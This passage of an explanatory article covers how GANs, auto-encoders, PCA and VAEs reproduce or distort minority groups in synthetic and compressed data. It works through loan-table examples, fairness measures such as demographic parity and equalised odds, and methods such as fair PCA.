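# Synthetic data from generative adversarial networks and auto-encoders: fidelity and fairness to minority groups

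## Synthetic records, compressed data and minority groups

Synthetic data are artificial records drawn from a model fitted to real records. The statistician Donald Rubin formalised the idea in 1993 as a safer way to release records about individuals to the public. People now also use synthetic data to share data, develop machine learning, test algorithms and make up for a lack of data (Turner, Stoel and de Wolf, *Synthetic Data Terminology in Official Statistics*, 2026). A generator is any fitted model used to produce such records.

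In the 2010s, researchers began using two kinds of neural network to generate synthetic data, the generative adversarial network (GAN) and the auto-encoder. Both learn from existing records, so when few of those records come from a particular group, a network can reproduce the group's data poorly even if it reproduces the majority's well. Decisions based on its output may then be wrong for that group. Here, a minority group is one with a small share of the records, whether it is defined by one attribute or several. A group defined by several attributes, such as older Black women, is called an intersection.

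### A table as a sample from a distribution

A hypothetical lender has 10,000 past applicants, 9,000 in group A and 1,000 in group B. In group A, 80% have a steady job, compared with 40% in group B. In both groups, 80% of people with a steady job repay, and 20% of those without one do.

| Group | Steady job | Applicants | Repay | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 7,200 | 5,760 | 1,440 |
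| A | no | 1,800 | 360 | 1,440 |
| B | yes | 400 | 320 | 80 |
| B | no | 600 | 120 | 480 |

Overall, 68% of A and 44% of B repay. The example assumes that the lender once lent to everybody and so knows how all 10,000 loans ended. Real lenders usually know this only for the people they accepted. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) counts this gap among the sources of biased data.

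Statisticians treat such a table as a sample from a joint distribution, which gives a probability to every combination of values. Three yes-or-no columns make eight combinations. The combination "group B, steady job, repays" covers 320 of 10,000 people, or 3.2%. A marginal distribution describes one column alone. In this table, 76% of applicants have a steady job, 65.6% repay, and 10% belong to B. A conditional distribution describes one column among people who share a value in another. For example, 40% of B have a steady job. The joint figure is the share of applicants in B, times the share of B with a steady job, times the share of those people who repay, or 10% × 40% × 80% = 3.2%.

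The marginals alone do not determine the joint distribution. If a generator drew each column separately, every column would look right on its own, but about 76% of the artificial B applicants would have a steady job instead of 40%, and having one would no longer predict repayment. People make such tables on purpose. Raab, McCall and Cavin (2025) discuss UK proposals to give researchers "low-fidelity" synthetic data, which do not keep the relationships between variables, so they can test their code before they get access to the real records.

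Fidelity is how closely the synthetic distribution matches the real one, overall or within a group. Utility is how well the synthetic data serve a stated use. Data with low fidelity can still be useful. According to the policy of Britain's statistics office, the ONS, a copy that matches only the number of rows, the number of columns and the file size may be good enough to estimate how long a program will run.

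Real tables have many more columns than this one. Twenty yes-or-no columns allow more than a million combinations, so nearly all of them are missing from a table of 10,000 rows, and a generator has to fill them in from patterns in the data. It has only 1,000 rows to learn those patterns for group B.

### Why people replace or compress real data

Privacy is the oldest reason for using synthetic data. *The Problem of Fairness in Synthetic Healthcare Data* (Bhanot, Qi and colleagues, 2021) points out that laws on medical records keep researchers away from data they could use, and that removing identities is slow, expensive and often blurs useful detail such as exact age. A hospital, for instance, can send a drug company a synthetic table when it cannot send the real one. However, synthetic data is not automatically private, because a generator can memorise the records it was fitted to.

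Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, explain that if a synthetic table is guaranteed to answer too many questions accurately, an attacker can use it to reconstruct the records of real individuals. They conclude that synthetic data can safely replace real data when the publisher knows in advance which analyses people will run, but that it is poorly suited to open-ended research that needs valid results.

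The other common reasons for generating synthetic data are to supplement scarce records and to balance groups. A lender with only 1,000 records from group B, for example, may want 9,000. Van Breugel and van der Schaar (2023), in *Beyond Privacy*, cite work in which extra synthetic rows improved predictions for small subgroups. Kulynych and colleagues think such claims probably overstate the benefit when the generator was trained only on the original table, because its output adds no new information about the group and studies have found at most modest gains over repeating existing rows. They expect larger gains when the generator also learned from outside data, as in medical imaging work that used external image collections. Their view seems more careful, since 9,000 artificial applicants generated from the lender's group B records would still be evidence about only 1,000 people. Susser,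 Schiff and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Health Data*, also worry that researchers will generate minority records because collecting real ones takes money and patient work with the communities.

People compress data to make it easier to plot, search and feed into another model. A loan file, for example, may have hundreds of columns, many of which overlap, and compression can reduce them to ten or twenty numbers per applicant. Later steps do not have access to any information that those numbers leave out.

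A GAN trains two networks against each other. One turns random numbers into artificial records, and the other learns to tell those records from real ones. Training pushes the first network to produce records that the second cannot distinguish from real ones, and these become the synthetic data.

An auto-encoder compresses a record into a short list of numbers, called a code, and then rebuilds the record from the code. It is trained to make the rebuilt record resemble the original. In a variational auto-encoder (VAE), the codes follow a known distribution, so the model can produce a new record from a code drawn at random from that distribution.

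GANs and auto-encoders are not the newest tools for generating tables. *FairDiffuseVQVAE* (2026) reports that diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into records in small steps, have closed most of the quality gap to real data. *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families* (2026), by Golob, Pentyala and De Cock, compared ten generators and found that an older GAN for tables did much worse than the diffusion model and methods that work from counts of column pairs. Much of the evidence about small groups still comes from GANs.

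### What can go wrong for a group

The group's share of the records can change. A generator might return 10,000 loan records with only 500 from group B, while 40% of those 500 still have steady jobs and job holders still repay at 80%. Anyone who uses the table to count applicants would be misled, though a lending rule learned from it might be the same. Bhanot and colleagues found that the proportions of some subgroups differed significantly from the original in a published synthetic copy of hospital records made by HealthGAN, a GAN for health data.

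The relations among a group's attributes can change even when its share of the records stays the same. Suppose the generator produces 1,000 records for group B, in which 40% of people have a steady job and 44% repay, but the two are no longer related. Then only 44% of B's job holders repay, against 80% in reality. Something similar happened in the same authors' second case, which used synthetic sleep data based on an American survey of how people spend their time. HealthGAN preserved the shares of the age and sex groups quite well but reproduced the sleep patterns of people aged 75 and over poorly. Good average quality can hide such a failure because a large majority dominates the average.

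The lost link can also change decisions about the group. Suppose the lender uses the table with the lost link to train a downstream classifier, a model fitted to the synthetic data and then applied to real people. The classifier uses group and job, and it approves anyone whose estimated chance of repaying exceeds one half. Decisions for group A don't change. In group B, the estimated chance is 44% even for job holders, so the lender refuses all 1,000 people, including the 320 who have steady jobs and would have repaid. This happens even though B's share of the table is correct and each of its columns is correct on its own.

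Experiments show that synthetic data can make decisions more or less fair. *Downstream Fairness Caveats with Synthetic Healthcare Data* (2022) reports comparisons in which synthetic data made a classifier fairer, and another in which the racial bias in the real records disappeared but new biases appeared. *Evaluating the Fairness Impact of Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2022) examines four generators with differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much any one person's record can affect the output. Three of them frequently made decisions less fair, and this tended to happen when the share of minority records fell. This is an association, but it suggests that losing minority records can contribute to unfair decisions.

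### Measuring fairness in decisions

The demographic parity gap is the difference between groups in the share of people who get the favourable decision:

gap = | P(loan | group A) − P(loan | group B) |

Golob and colleagues measure the gap between groups by training a classifier on the synthetic table and applying it to real people whose records were not used to train the generator. If the classifier predicts a high income for 50% of the men and 17% of the women, the gap is 0.33. If the classifier were tested on synthetic records instead, a generator could score well by producing a population fairer than the real one.

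Two further measures compare decisions with actual outcomes. The true positive rate is the share of people with the good outcome who get the favourable decision. For a loan, this is the number of repayers accepted divided by the number of all repayers. The false positive rate is the share of people with the bad outcome who get the favourable decision. Equalised odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), requires both rates to be equal across groups. Their weaker condition, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates.

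Now let the lender follow a simple rule and lend to everyone with a steady job.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who get a loan | 80% | 40% | 40 |
| True positive rate | 5,760 / 6,120 = 94.1% | 320 / 440 = 72.7% | 21.4 |
| False positive rate | 1,440 / 2,880 = 50.0% | 80 / 560 = 14.3% | 35.7 |
| Share of correct decisions | 80% | 80% | 0 |

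The rule does not use group membership and is equally accurate in both groups, but it fails demographic parity and equalised odds. People who would have repaid but were refused account for a fifth of its mistakes in group A (360 of 1,800) and three fifths in group B (120 of 200).

Hardt and colleagues raise two objections to demographic parity, and the loan table illustrates both. The first is that a lender can satisfy it by choosing some borrowers at random. If the lender also lent to 400 of the 600 B applicants without steady jobs, picked at random, 80% of each group would get loans, but 320 of the 400 extra borrowers would probably default, which would not help them. The second is that demographic parity rules out perfect decisions. A lender who could foresee every outcome would lend to 68% of A and 44% of B, which satisfies equalised odds exactly but leaves a gap of 24 points.

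Equalised odds also has a weakness, because it assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct. Equal opportunity ignores false positives, which *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) considers a mistake where false positives cause the harm. For example, when an employer is choosing whom to dismiss, a false positive is a good worker who loses their job.

### Two aims that share the name of fairness

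One aim is to reproduce every group equally well. In *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) assume that the real data are sound and ask whether one group loses more than another when synthetic records replace the real ones. They call this unequal loss disparate impact. With a perfect generator in this sense, the lender would get a table in which 40% of B have steady jobs, and the simple rule would still have its 40-point gap.

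The best argument for reproducing each group faithfully is that users often cannot see the real records, so they cannot notice when one group is wrong. Bhanot and colleagues wrote during the COVID-19 pandemic, when racial and ethnic minorities in the United States were dying at far higher rates. A health policy based on synthetic patients would fit those people only if the synthetic patients resembled them. Research on discrimination depends even more on faithful copies, because if groups A and B differ in how often they hold steady jobs, a synthetic table that shows them as equal removes the disparity being studied. Faithful data also let whoever makes the decision choose the fairness criterion. Andrey and colleagues advise people who want demographic parity to use a learning method that enforces it.

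The other aim is to depart deliberately from real data that are thought to record an injustice. Van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues (2021), in *DECAF*, observe that people who build models on public data may not know that the data are biased or how to remove the bias. If the publisher removes it before release, every later user benefits. Golob and colleagues make a more recent version of this argument for agencies and regulators. They argue that a body releasing synthetic data has to choose a generator anyway, and can choose one that leaves out an unfair influence, such as the effect of race on loan refusals through postcode.

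This second case is strongest when the records misdescribe the group. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of two groups that reoffend equally often while police arrest one of them more. A model trained on the arrests would learn to discriminate, and a faithful synthetic copy would reproduce the error. Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar problem in lending. Files that include only loans from formal institutions understate the repayment record of immigrant communities whose members lent to one another informally. Correcting such a table makes it more accurate. Mitchell and colleagues distinguish this from societal bias, where the figures are accurate but the conditions behind them are objectionable. If employers turned B applicants away, the 40% figure is correct, and raising it makes the table describe conditions that do not yet exist.

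A table that only looks fair achieves neither aim. Deleting the group column from the loan data prevents anyone from finding a gap in it, but a lender who learns the steady-job rule from that data will still accept 80% of real A applicants and 40% of real B applicants. *Synthetic Data* (2022) warns more generally that a model trained on "fair" synthetic data may stop being fair when applied to real people. Equal group sizes do not guarantee fairness either. *FairDiffuseVQVAE* draws the protected attribute uniformly and counts the result as demographic parity by construction. Under the definition above, this is true only if the outcome does not depend on the group drawn. If the table had 5,000 applicants from each group and 40% of B applicants still had steady jobs, the gap would remain 40 points.

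The right aim for a given table depends on an assumption that the table cannot confirm. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) distinguish the qualities a decision-maker cares about from the measurements used in their place. The view they label "what you see is what you get" holds that the measurements are close to the truth, so similar measurements deserve similar decisions. The view "we're all equal" holds that the groups do not differ in the underlying quality, or that society should treat them as if they did not, so gaps in the measurements call for correction. Trusting skewed measurements carries the skew into the decisions, while equalising groups that do differ gives some members of the better-performing group worse decisions than less able members of the other.

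## Reducing dimensions with an auto-encoder

Many projects compress their records first, so a group can lose its structure before anyone generates a synthetic record or trains a classifier. An auto-encoder joins two neural networks, an encoder that compresses each record into a code and a decoder that rebuilds the record from that code.

### From record to code and back

Suppose the lender holds 200 columns on each applicant. It first converts every column to numbers, so a yes-or-no answer becomes 1 or 0. Analysts usually also rescale amounts such as income so that columns in large units do not dominate. The encoder passes the 200 numbers through one or more layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and usually applies a simple non-linear function to each sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. The encoder's last layer has only a few outputs, say ten, which form the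 code. The decoder has similar layers but ends with 200 outputs, which form the reconstruction.

The weights start out random. During training, the computer measures how far the reconstructions are from the originals, changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the difference, and repeats this many times. The usual measure is the mean squared error, which *PCAE* (2026), a paper on estimating how long a code needs to be, writes as

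loss = (1/n) Σ ‖xᵢ − D(E(xᵢ))‖²

Here xᵢ is record i, E is the encoder, D is the decoder, and the squared double bars denote the sum of the squared differences over all columns. Training requires no labels because each record is its own target.

The analyst sets the code length before training. With a code of 200 numbers, the network could copy each record, but each number removed forces it to discard some information. Analysts commonly try several lengths and stop where the error no longer falls much, using only the average error over all held-out records.

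Synthetic data can also lack whatever the code leaves out. A VAE and medGAN, a GAN for health records, both generate new records with a decoder, so neither can reproduce what its decoder never learned about a group.

### Why a linear auto-encoder amounts to PCA

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a much older method that finds the directions along which data vary most and describes each record by its position along them. An auto-encoder without non-linear functions does almost the same thing and is simple enough to work out by hand.

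Take columns with their means subtracted and a code of k numbers. A linear decoder multiplies each number in the code by a fixed vector and adds up the results. Every reconstruction therefore lies in the same flat k-dimensional subspace, which is a line for k = 1 and a plane for k = 2. The point in that subspace closest to a record is its perpendicular projection, so the best encoder sends each record there. By Pythagoras, the squared length of the record splits into a part that the code keeps and a part that it loses. Averaged over all records, this gives

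mean squared error = total variance − variance inside the subspace

The total variance is fixed, so the smallest error comes from the subspace that contains the most variance, and PCA chooses that same subspace.

The codes from a linear auto-encoder and PCA can still contain different numbers. Plaut (2018), in *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders*, notes that the network's weights span the same subspace as PCA but don't match its directions. For example, the encoder could double every number and the decoder could halve it, without changing the reconstructions.

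With non-linear layers, the reconstructions can follow a curved surface, as *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) constructs data with a hidden direction that a linear auto-encoder misses entirely. However, non-linear networks normally minimise the same average over records, and that average puts small groups at a disadvantage.

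### How the average treats a small group

With two groups, the loss is

loss = (share of A × error of A) + (share of B × error of B)

Suppose a dataset has two columns, with 90% of its records in group A and 10% in group B. The columns are centred and uncorrelated within each group. Their variances are 4 and 1 in group A, and 1 and 9 in group B. Across all records, column one has variance 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7, and column two has variance 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8. A one-number code therefore keeps column one. Group A loses 1 of its 5 units of variance, or 20%, while group B loses 9 of its 10, or 90%.

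A different direction makes the two errors equal. Let the code be x₁ cos θ + x₂ sin θ, and write s for sin² θ. The code keeps 4(1 − s) + s of A's variance and (1 − s) + 9s of B's, which leaves these errors:

error of A = 5 − (4 − 3s) = 1 + 3s

error of B = 10 − (1 + 8s) = 9 − 8s

The two errors are equal when s = 8/11, which puts the direction about 58.5 degrees from column one. Both are then 35/11, or about 3.18.

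| One-number code | Error of A | Error of B | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column one (PCA's choice) | 1 (20% of variance) | 9 (90%) | 1.8 |
| Equal-error direction | 3.18 (64%) | 3.18 (32%) | 3.18 |
| Column two | 4 (80%) | 1 (10%) | 3.7 |

This substantially raises the average error, from 1.8 to 3.18, and more than triples A's error. The errors are also equal only in squared units, since A now loses twice as large a share of its variance as B.

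Group size explains only part of the problem. When the groups are weighted equally, PCA favours the one with the larger spread. In this example, column two would then have the larger average variance (5 against 2.5), so PCA would keep it and A would lose 80%. PCA switches to column two when B's weight passes 3/11, or about 27%. *Multi-Criteria Dimensionality Reduction with Applications to Fairness* (Tantipongpipat, Samadi and colleagues, 2019) shows that PCA is unstable near such a tipping point. In the paper's example, PCA alternated between favouring one group and the other across repeated samples from the same population, and rarely settled in between.

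### Fair PCA

In *The Price of Fair PCA*, Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues (2018) found this kind of gap in photographs. They ran PCA on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of face images, at 1,764 pixels per image. The average reconstruction error was higher for women than for men, and with a 20-number code the gap reached about 10% of the total error. The gap remained when they drew samples of 1,000 faces in which men and women were equally likely, so the shortage of women in the collection cannot fully explain it.

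Their remedy, fair PCA, uses one code for everybody but changes what it minimises. For each group, they take the error under the shared code and subtract the error that the group would have under its own best code of the same length. They call the difference the group's loss, and fair PCA minimises the larger of the two average losses:

minimise max { loss(A) / |A| , loss(B) / |B| }

Here |A| and |B| are the numbers of records in groups A and B. In the two-column example, each group's own best code leaves an error of 1, so equalizing the errors gives the same direction as equalizing the losses.

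The subtraction matters when one group is inherently harder to compress. Suppose both columns have a variance of 5 in one group, while another group has variances of 4 and 0. Every one-number code leaves the first group with an error of 5. A method that minimised the larger raw error would therefore rate the two columns equally, even though keeping column one preserves the second group perfectly and keeping column two loses all of its variation. Fair PCA keeps column one. This seems the better criterion for comparing groups, although a group with a small loss can still have a large error.

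Samadi and colleagues prove that with two groups the best solution always gives both the same average loss. On the face images, this shared loss was roughly midway between the losses of men and women under ordinary PCA, so women's loss fell and men's rose.

The "one extra dimension" in the paper's subtitle comes from the algorithm. Searching over subspaces directly is hard, so the algorithm first solves an easier problem in which it may keep a direction partially. The solution partially keeps at most two directions, and keeping scaled versions of both can make the code one number longer than requested. Tantipongpipat and colleagues later proved that two groups do not need the extra number. For k groups, they reduced the possible excess from k − 1 to √(2k + ¼) − 3/2, rounded down. With ten groups, that is three extra numbers instead of nine. They also showed that the exact problem is NP-hard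 when the number of groups is not fixed in advance, even for a one-number code. No known method solves it quickly in every case, which matters to anyone who wants to protect many intersections at once.

Speed is no longer much of an obstacle to fair PCA with two groups. On a face dataset reduced to 50 dimensions, *Hidden Convexity of Fair PCA and Fast Solver via Eigenvalue Optimization* (2025) reports 4.8 seconds for ordinary PCA, 6.7 seconds for its fair version and 54 seconds for the 2018 approach. The method extends to three groups but not yet to four.

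Another problem is that shortening a fair code can make it unfair, since two groups with equal losses at ten numbers may have unequal losses at the first five. Matakos, Ciaperoni and Mannila (2025), in *Fair PCA, One Component at a Time*, therefore build the code one number at a time. On COMPAS, a dataset of American criminal defendants, their method gave two groups equal losses at every code length below eight.

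Xu, Yang and Wood (2026), in *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis*, minimise the average error plus a penalty of λ times the largest loss of any group. They used this to compress activity records from 6,055 Americans, reducing each record from 288 five-minute averages to two numbers. Under ordinary PCA, people aged 6 to 17 nearly always had the largest loss, although they were not the smallest age group and all four groups had equal weight. With λ = 0.1, the largest loss on held-out people fell by a median of 18.5%, while the average error rose by only 0.053%. The three older groups all did somewhat worse. For example, the median loss of those aged 40 to 64 rose from 85 to 108, still far below the young people's 237.

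Fairness raised the average error much less here than in the two-column example. Xu and colleagues prove that tilting the code slightly usually helps the worst-off group in proportion to the tilt, while the average error grows only with the square of the tilt. This requires some correlation, within the worst-off group, between the directions that PCA keeps and those it discards. The two-column example has none, so B's gain also grows only with the square of the tilt. A penalty below about 0.24 changes nothing there, and a larger one moves the code straight to the equal-error direction. Real columns nearly always have some correlation, so a small increase in average error is probably more typical, at least for modest corrections.

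Small groups also limit how well the correction works, because the method estimates each group's variances from that group's records. In a simulation by Xu and colleagues with 200 columns and groups of 300, 150 and 100 records, a penalty of 0.5 cut the largest loss by 25.5%, and by 39.3% with three times as many records.

Recent work also examines which groups to consider. *Identifying Representational Biases in Datasets Using PCA* (2026) searches for the split of the records that PCA treats most unequally. The resulting gaps were much larger than those between groups defined by attributes such as daytime or evening attendance, and at several code lengths the larger group had the higher loss. In *Worst-case low-rank approximations*, Fries and colleagues (2026) prove that a code that protects the worst-off of several hospitals also protects a new hospital that contributed no data, provided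 the new hospital's pattern of variation is a mixture of the observed ones.

Xu and colleagues show that, under a condition that often holds, fair PCA is equivalent to ordinary PCA with more weight on the worst-off groups. An analyst can apply similar weights to the loss of any auto-encoder, including a non-linear one. *Fair Anomaly Detection For Imbalanced Groups* (2024) takes this approach, but unlike with PCA, training is not guaranteed to find the best solution.

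### What happens when people use the codes

Clustering and nearest-neighbour search depend on distances between records. In the two-column example, PCA's code preserves 80% of the average squared distance between two members of A but only 10% of that between two members of B. Two members of B at (1, 6) and (1, −6) get the same code, as does a member of A at (1, 0). If a doctor searched for patients similar to one of them, the other two would be perfect matches, and a clustering program would put all three together. Someone looking at the clusters might conclude that B is uniform, when it varies more than A.

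Anomaly detection can harm people more directly, because banks and insurers use it to pick out unusual records for investigation. One common method is to train an auto-encoder on all the records and flag those with a large reconstruction error as suspect. *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection* (2024) points out that this method will flag too many members of any group that is hard to compress.

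In the two-column example, suppose there are 10,000 people, the columns follow normal distributions, and the system flags anyone with a squared error above 9. It flags about 24 of the 9,000 people in A and 317 of the 1,000 in B. Group B is a tenth of the population but 93% of the people flagged, even though these 317 people are ordinary members of their group. With the equal-error direction, the errors have the same distribution in both groups, so a threshold that flagged 341 people would flag only about 34 from B.

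Some systems instead flag people whose codes lie far from the centre of a cluster, and the same code then fails in the opposite direction. The codes have a variance of 4 in A and 1 in B, so a system that flagged codes more than 4 from zero would pick about 410 people from A and almost certainly nobody from B. It would miss a fraudulent record in B that was odd only in column two.

*FairOD* (2020) adds a term to the auto-encoder's loss that pushes the groups towards equal flag rates and is meant to preserve the ranking of records within each group. The trained model can score a new person without using their group. Equal flag rates make sense if true anomalies are equally common in both groups. If they are not, the system has to flag normal records in one group or miss anomalies in the other. Unlabelled data is not enough to determine which case applies.

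### Codes that hide the group

Other methods, sometimes also called fair PCA, aim for a code that carries no information about group membership. For example, in *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning*, Kleindessner, Donini and colleagues (2023) seek codes that make the groups hard to tell apart, and accept a worse approximation of the data in return. Samadi and colleagues state that their goal is different, since they want a code that is equally informative about both groups.

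*The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (Louizos, Swersky and colleagues, 2015) introduced the best-known auto-encoder of this type, which is built from a VAE. The decoder receives the person's group separately, so the code doesn't need to contain it. Training pushes all codes towards one common distribution. A further penalty, the maximum mean discrepancy, compares averages of many functions of the code between the groups. With suitable functions, it is zero only if the two groups' codes have identical distributions. Louizos and colleagues also trained the model to predict the outcome from the code because, when group and outcome are correlated, removing information about the group can also remove information about the outcome.

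Adversarial methods train a second network to predict the group from the code, and train the encoder to prevent this. *Achieving Counterfactual Fairness for Anomaly Detection* (2023) applies this to an auto-encoder and balances it against reconstruction error. Hiding the group from the second network does not by itself equalise the reconstruction errors, which determine who is flagged as an anomaly. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2019) also cites a finding that adversarial training is unnecessary for this purpose and sometimes counter-productive.

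To check whether a code hides the group, researchers train a new classifier, called a probe, to predict the group from the code. Louizos and colleagues used a simple linear probe and a stronger one, a random forest. On records of 147,473 patients, the random forest predicted the group better than chance but the linear probe did not, so a code that hides the group from a weak probe can still reveal it to a stronger one.

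Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, ran a larger test on five tables and two chest X-ray tasks. They used five probes and reported the best. To make the groups' outcomes differ more, they first removed half of the positive cases from the group that had fewer. The figures below are AUROC scores, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. Each cell compares ordinary training with the strongest attempt at hiding, which used invertible networks called normalising flows.

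| Dataset | Probe predicts group | Model predicts outcome | Demographic parity gap | Equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.93 → 0.58 | 0.89 → 0.79 | 0.40 → 0.04 | 0.28 → 0.40 |
| Dutch | 0.77 → 0.52 | 0.90 → 0.71 | 0.30 → 0.01 | 0.05 → 0.31 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.63 → 0.52 | 0.75 → 0.68 | 0.07 → 0.01 | 0.08 → 0.14 |
| X-ray, edema | 0.98 → 0.62 | 0.84 → 0.83 | 0.15 → 0.01 | 0.10 → 0.05 |

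No method removed all information about group membership from the codes. Hiding this information nearly closed the demographic parity gap in all seven datasets, but it widened the equalised odds gap in four of them and narrowed it in three. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found benefits because their methods had left some group information in the codes.

The conflict with equalised odds arises because the groups repay at different rates, 68% for A and 44% for B in the loan table. Equalised odds requires both groups to have the same true positive rate, T, and the same false positive rate, F. A's approval rate is then 0.68T + 0.32F and B's is 0.44T + 0.56F, which differ by 0.24(T − F). A decision based on a code that hides the group completely must approve both groups at the same rate, so T must equal F, and repayers are then no more likely than defaulters to get a loan.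 Parikh and colleagues also cite a result that, under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their outcome rates, which is 24 percentage points here.

A milder goal is to hide the group only among people with the same outcome, so that repayers in A and B have similar codes, and so do defaulters. This is compatible with equalised odds. On the Dutch data, this approach left a gap of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.89. Parikh and colleagues see no reason to prefer hiding the group completely, and their results support this view.

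Both versions conflict with preserving a group's structure when someone uses the codes without the group label. In the loan data, steady jobs are twice as common in A as in B, so having one is evidence of being in A. A code that hides membership must blur the job column or give it different meanings in the two groups. The two-column example shows an extreme form of the second option. If the encoder and decoder both know the group, the code can be column one divided by 2 for A and column two divided by 3 for B. Both groups' codes have a variance of 1, and if the columns are normally distributed, nobody can guess the group from them. The reconstructions are as good as each group could get on its own. But a code of 1 describes a different column in each group, so comparing people across groups by their codes is meaningless. This in effect gives each group a separate model, which Samadi and colleagues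 avoided because of legal and ethical concerns.

Hiding an attribute works best when it is irrelevant to the task. Louizos and colleagues also removed lighting direction from photographs of 38 people. A linear probe's accuracy at predicting the lighting fell from 96% to 57%, while accuracy at recognizing the person rose from 78% to about 85%. Sex, age and race are rarely this irrelevant to income or health.

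### Checking the error by group and code length

Anyone training an auto-encoder should compute the reconstruction error separately for each group, on held-out records and at several code lengths. Three figures are useful at each length: the raw error, the error as a share of the group's own variance, and the excess over the error of an auto-encoder with the same code length trained on that group alone. For group B with a one-number code, these are 9, 90% and 8. The large excess indicates that a better code of the same length exists for B, so reweighting may help. If the excess were small but the error still large, B would need a longer code. Lengthening the code is often the easiest remedy in either case. On Samadi and colleagues' credit data, which had 21 columns, the errors for more and less educated people both fell as the code grew and reached zero at 21 numbers.

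A low squared error can hide the loss of an important feature. *Gone With the Bits* (Qiu, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) tested nine neural image compressors on faces of four racial groups. Pixel errors were nearly identical across the groups at every level of compression. Yet as the codes shrank, African faces came out with lighter skin, and human annotators' ability to recognise the original skin type fell by 32%. Training on racially balanced data helped with one dataset but not another, possibly because skin types within each race were still unbalanced. A similar check for tables compares particular columns and relationships before and after reconstruction. If 80% of B's job holders repay in the original records, about 80% should do so in the reconstructed ones.

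The analyst should report each figure alongside the number of people it is based on. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) found that heavy compression widened the gaps in face-recognition error between demographic groups, but its three darkest skin-tone categories contained only four, seven and five people. Replacing a single person in groups this small could change the result, so the analyst should also repeat the calculation over many random splits and report how much the result varies.

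## Generating records with a variational auto-encoder

The decoder of an ordinary auto-encoder can turn any code into a record, but random codes usually produce poor ones. Training only requires the decoder to reconstruct each real record from its code, so the encoder may put group A's codes between 0 and 5, group B's between 40 and 42, and none anywhere else. The analyst then has no rule for drawing new codes, and the decoder has not been trained on codes near 20. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026), a paper on models that imitate demonstrated behaviour, reports that output from random codes quickly became noisy when training did nothing to organise the codes.

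*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the VAE. Its encoder gives each record a distribution of codes instead of a single code, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number in the code. Training also pulls these distributions towards a fixed one, the prior, in which every number is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. To make a new record, the analyst draws a code from the prior and decodes it.

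### The evidence lower bound

Ideally, training would maximise the probability that the model gives to the real records. Computing this probability means averaging over every code that could have produced each record, which is rarely feasible. Kingma and Welling instead maximise a quantity that never exceeds its logarithm, the evidence lower bound:

log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

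Here x is the record, z is a code, p(z) is the prior, and q(z | x) is the distribution of codes that the encoder gives to x.

The first term on the right measures reconstruction. It is the log probability that the decoder gives to the original record, averaged over codes from the record's cloud. If the decoder gives a probability of 0.9 to the correct answer in a yes-or-no column, that column contributes ln 0.9, or −0.11. At a probability of 0.1, it contributes −2.30. For a numerical column with a normal distribution, the contribution falls as the squared error grows. The term is measured in nats, and a gain of one nat makes the record about 2.7 times as probable.

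The second term subtracts the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the cloud is from the prior. For each number in the code, it equals

½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

This penalty is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, but the number then carries no information about the record. When μ = 2 and σ = 0.5, the penalty is 2.32 nats. Every piece of information in the code therefore adds a penalty, and it raises the bound only if it improves reconstruction by more than that penalty.

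During training, the computer must calculate how a small change in each weight would change the bound, and a random draw in the middle of the network blocks that calculation. Kingma and Welling avoid this problem by drawing a separate random number ε from a standard normal distribution and setting z = μ + σε. The code z is still random, but it is an ordinary function of μ and σ, so the computer can trace the effect of each weight. They found that one draw per record was enough when each training step used about 100 records.

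### TVAE, a version for tables

Xu, Skoularidou and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling Tabular Data using Conditional GAN*, adapted the VAE to tables as TVAE. It represents each category as a one-hot vector (all zeros except for a single one). It represents each number by which peak of the column's distribution it belongs to and where it falls within that peak. The encoder and decoder each have two hidden layers of 128 units, and the latent code has 128 numbers.

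The decoder outputs a distribution for each column. Categories and peaks get a list of probabilities, and positions within a peak get a normal distribution whose spread the network learns. TVAE then multiplies the columns together:

p(row | code) = p(column 1 | code) × p(column 2 | code) × …

The decoder treats the columns as independent given the latent code, so the code must capture any relation between two columns, whether within a group or across the whole table.

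In the loan table, the code needs to record only whether the applicant has a steady job. Group and repayment are unrelated among people with the same job status, so the decoder can draw them separately and still produce a group B in which 40% have steady jobs and 80% of job holders repay. A code that records only the group would give each group the right share of job holders and repayers, but would lose the link between job status and repayment within each group. A lender who approved anyone with an estimated chance of repaying above one half would then accept all of A and refuse all of B, as in the earlier example of a lost link. If the code recorded nothing, all the columns would be independent.

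### Codes that ignore a small group

*Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (2019) defines posterior collapse as the state in which the encoder's distribution over codes matches the prior for every record, so the code carries no information about the record. Total collapse is easy to notice, but a code can also work well for most records while leaving out whatever distinguishes a small group. A simplified case shows why training may favour this.

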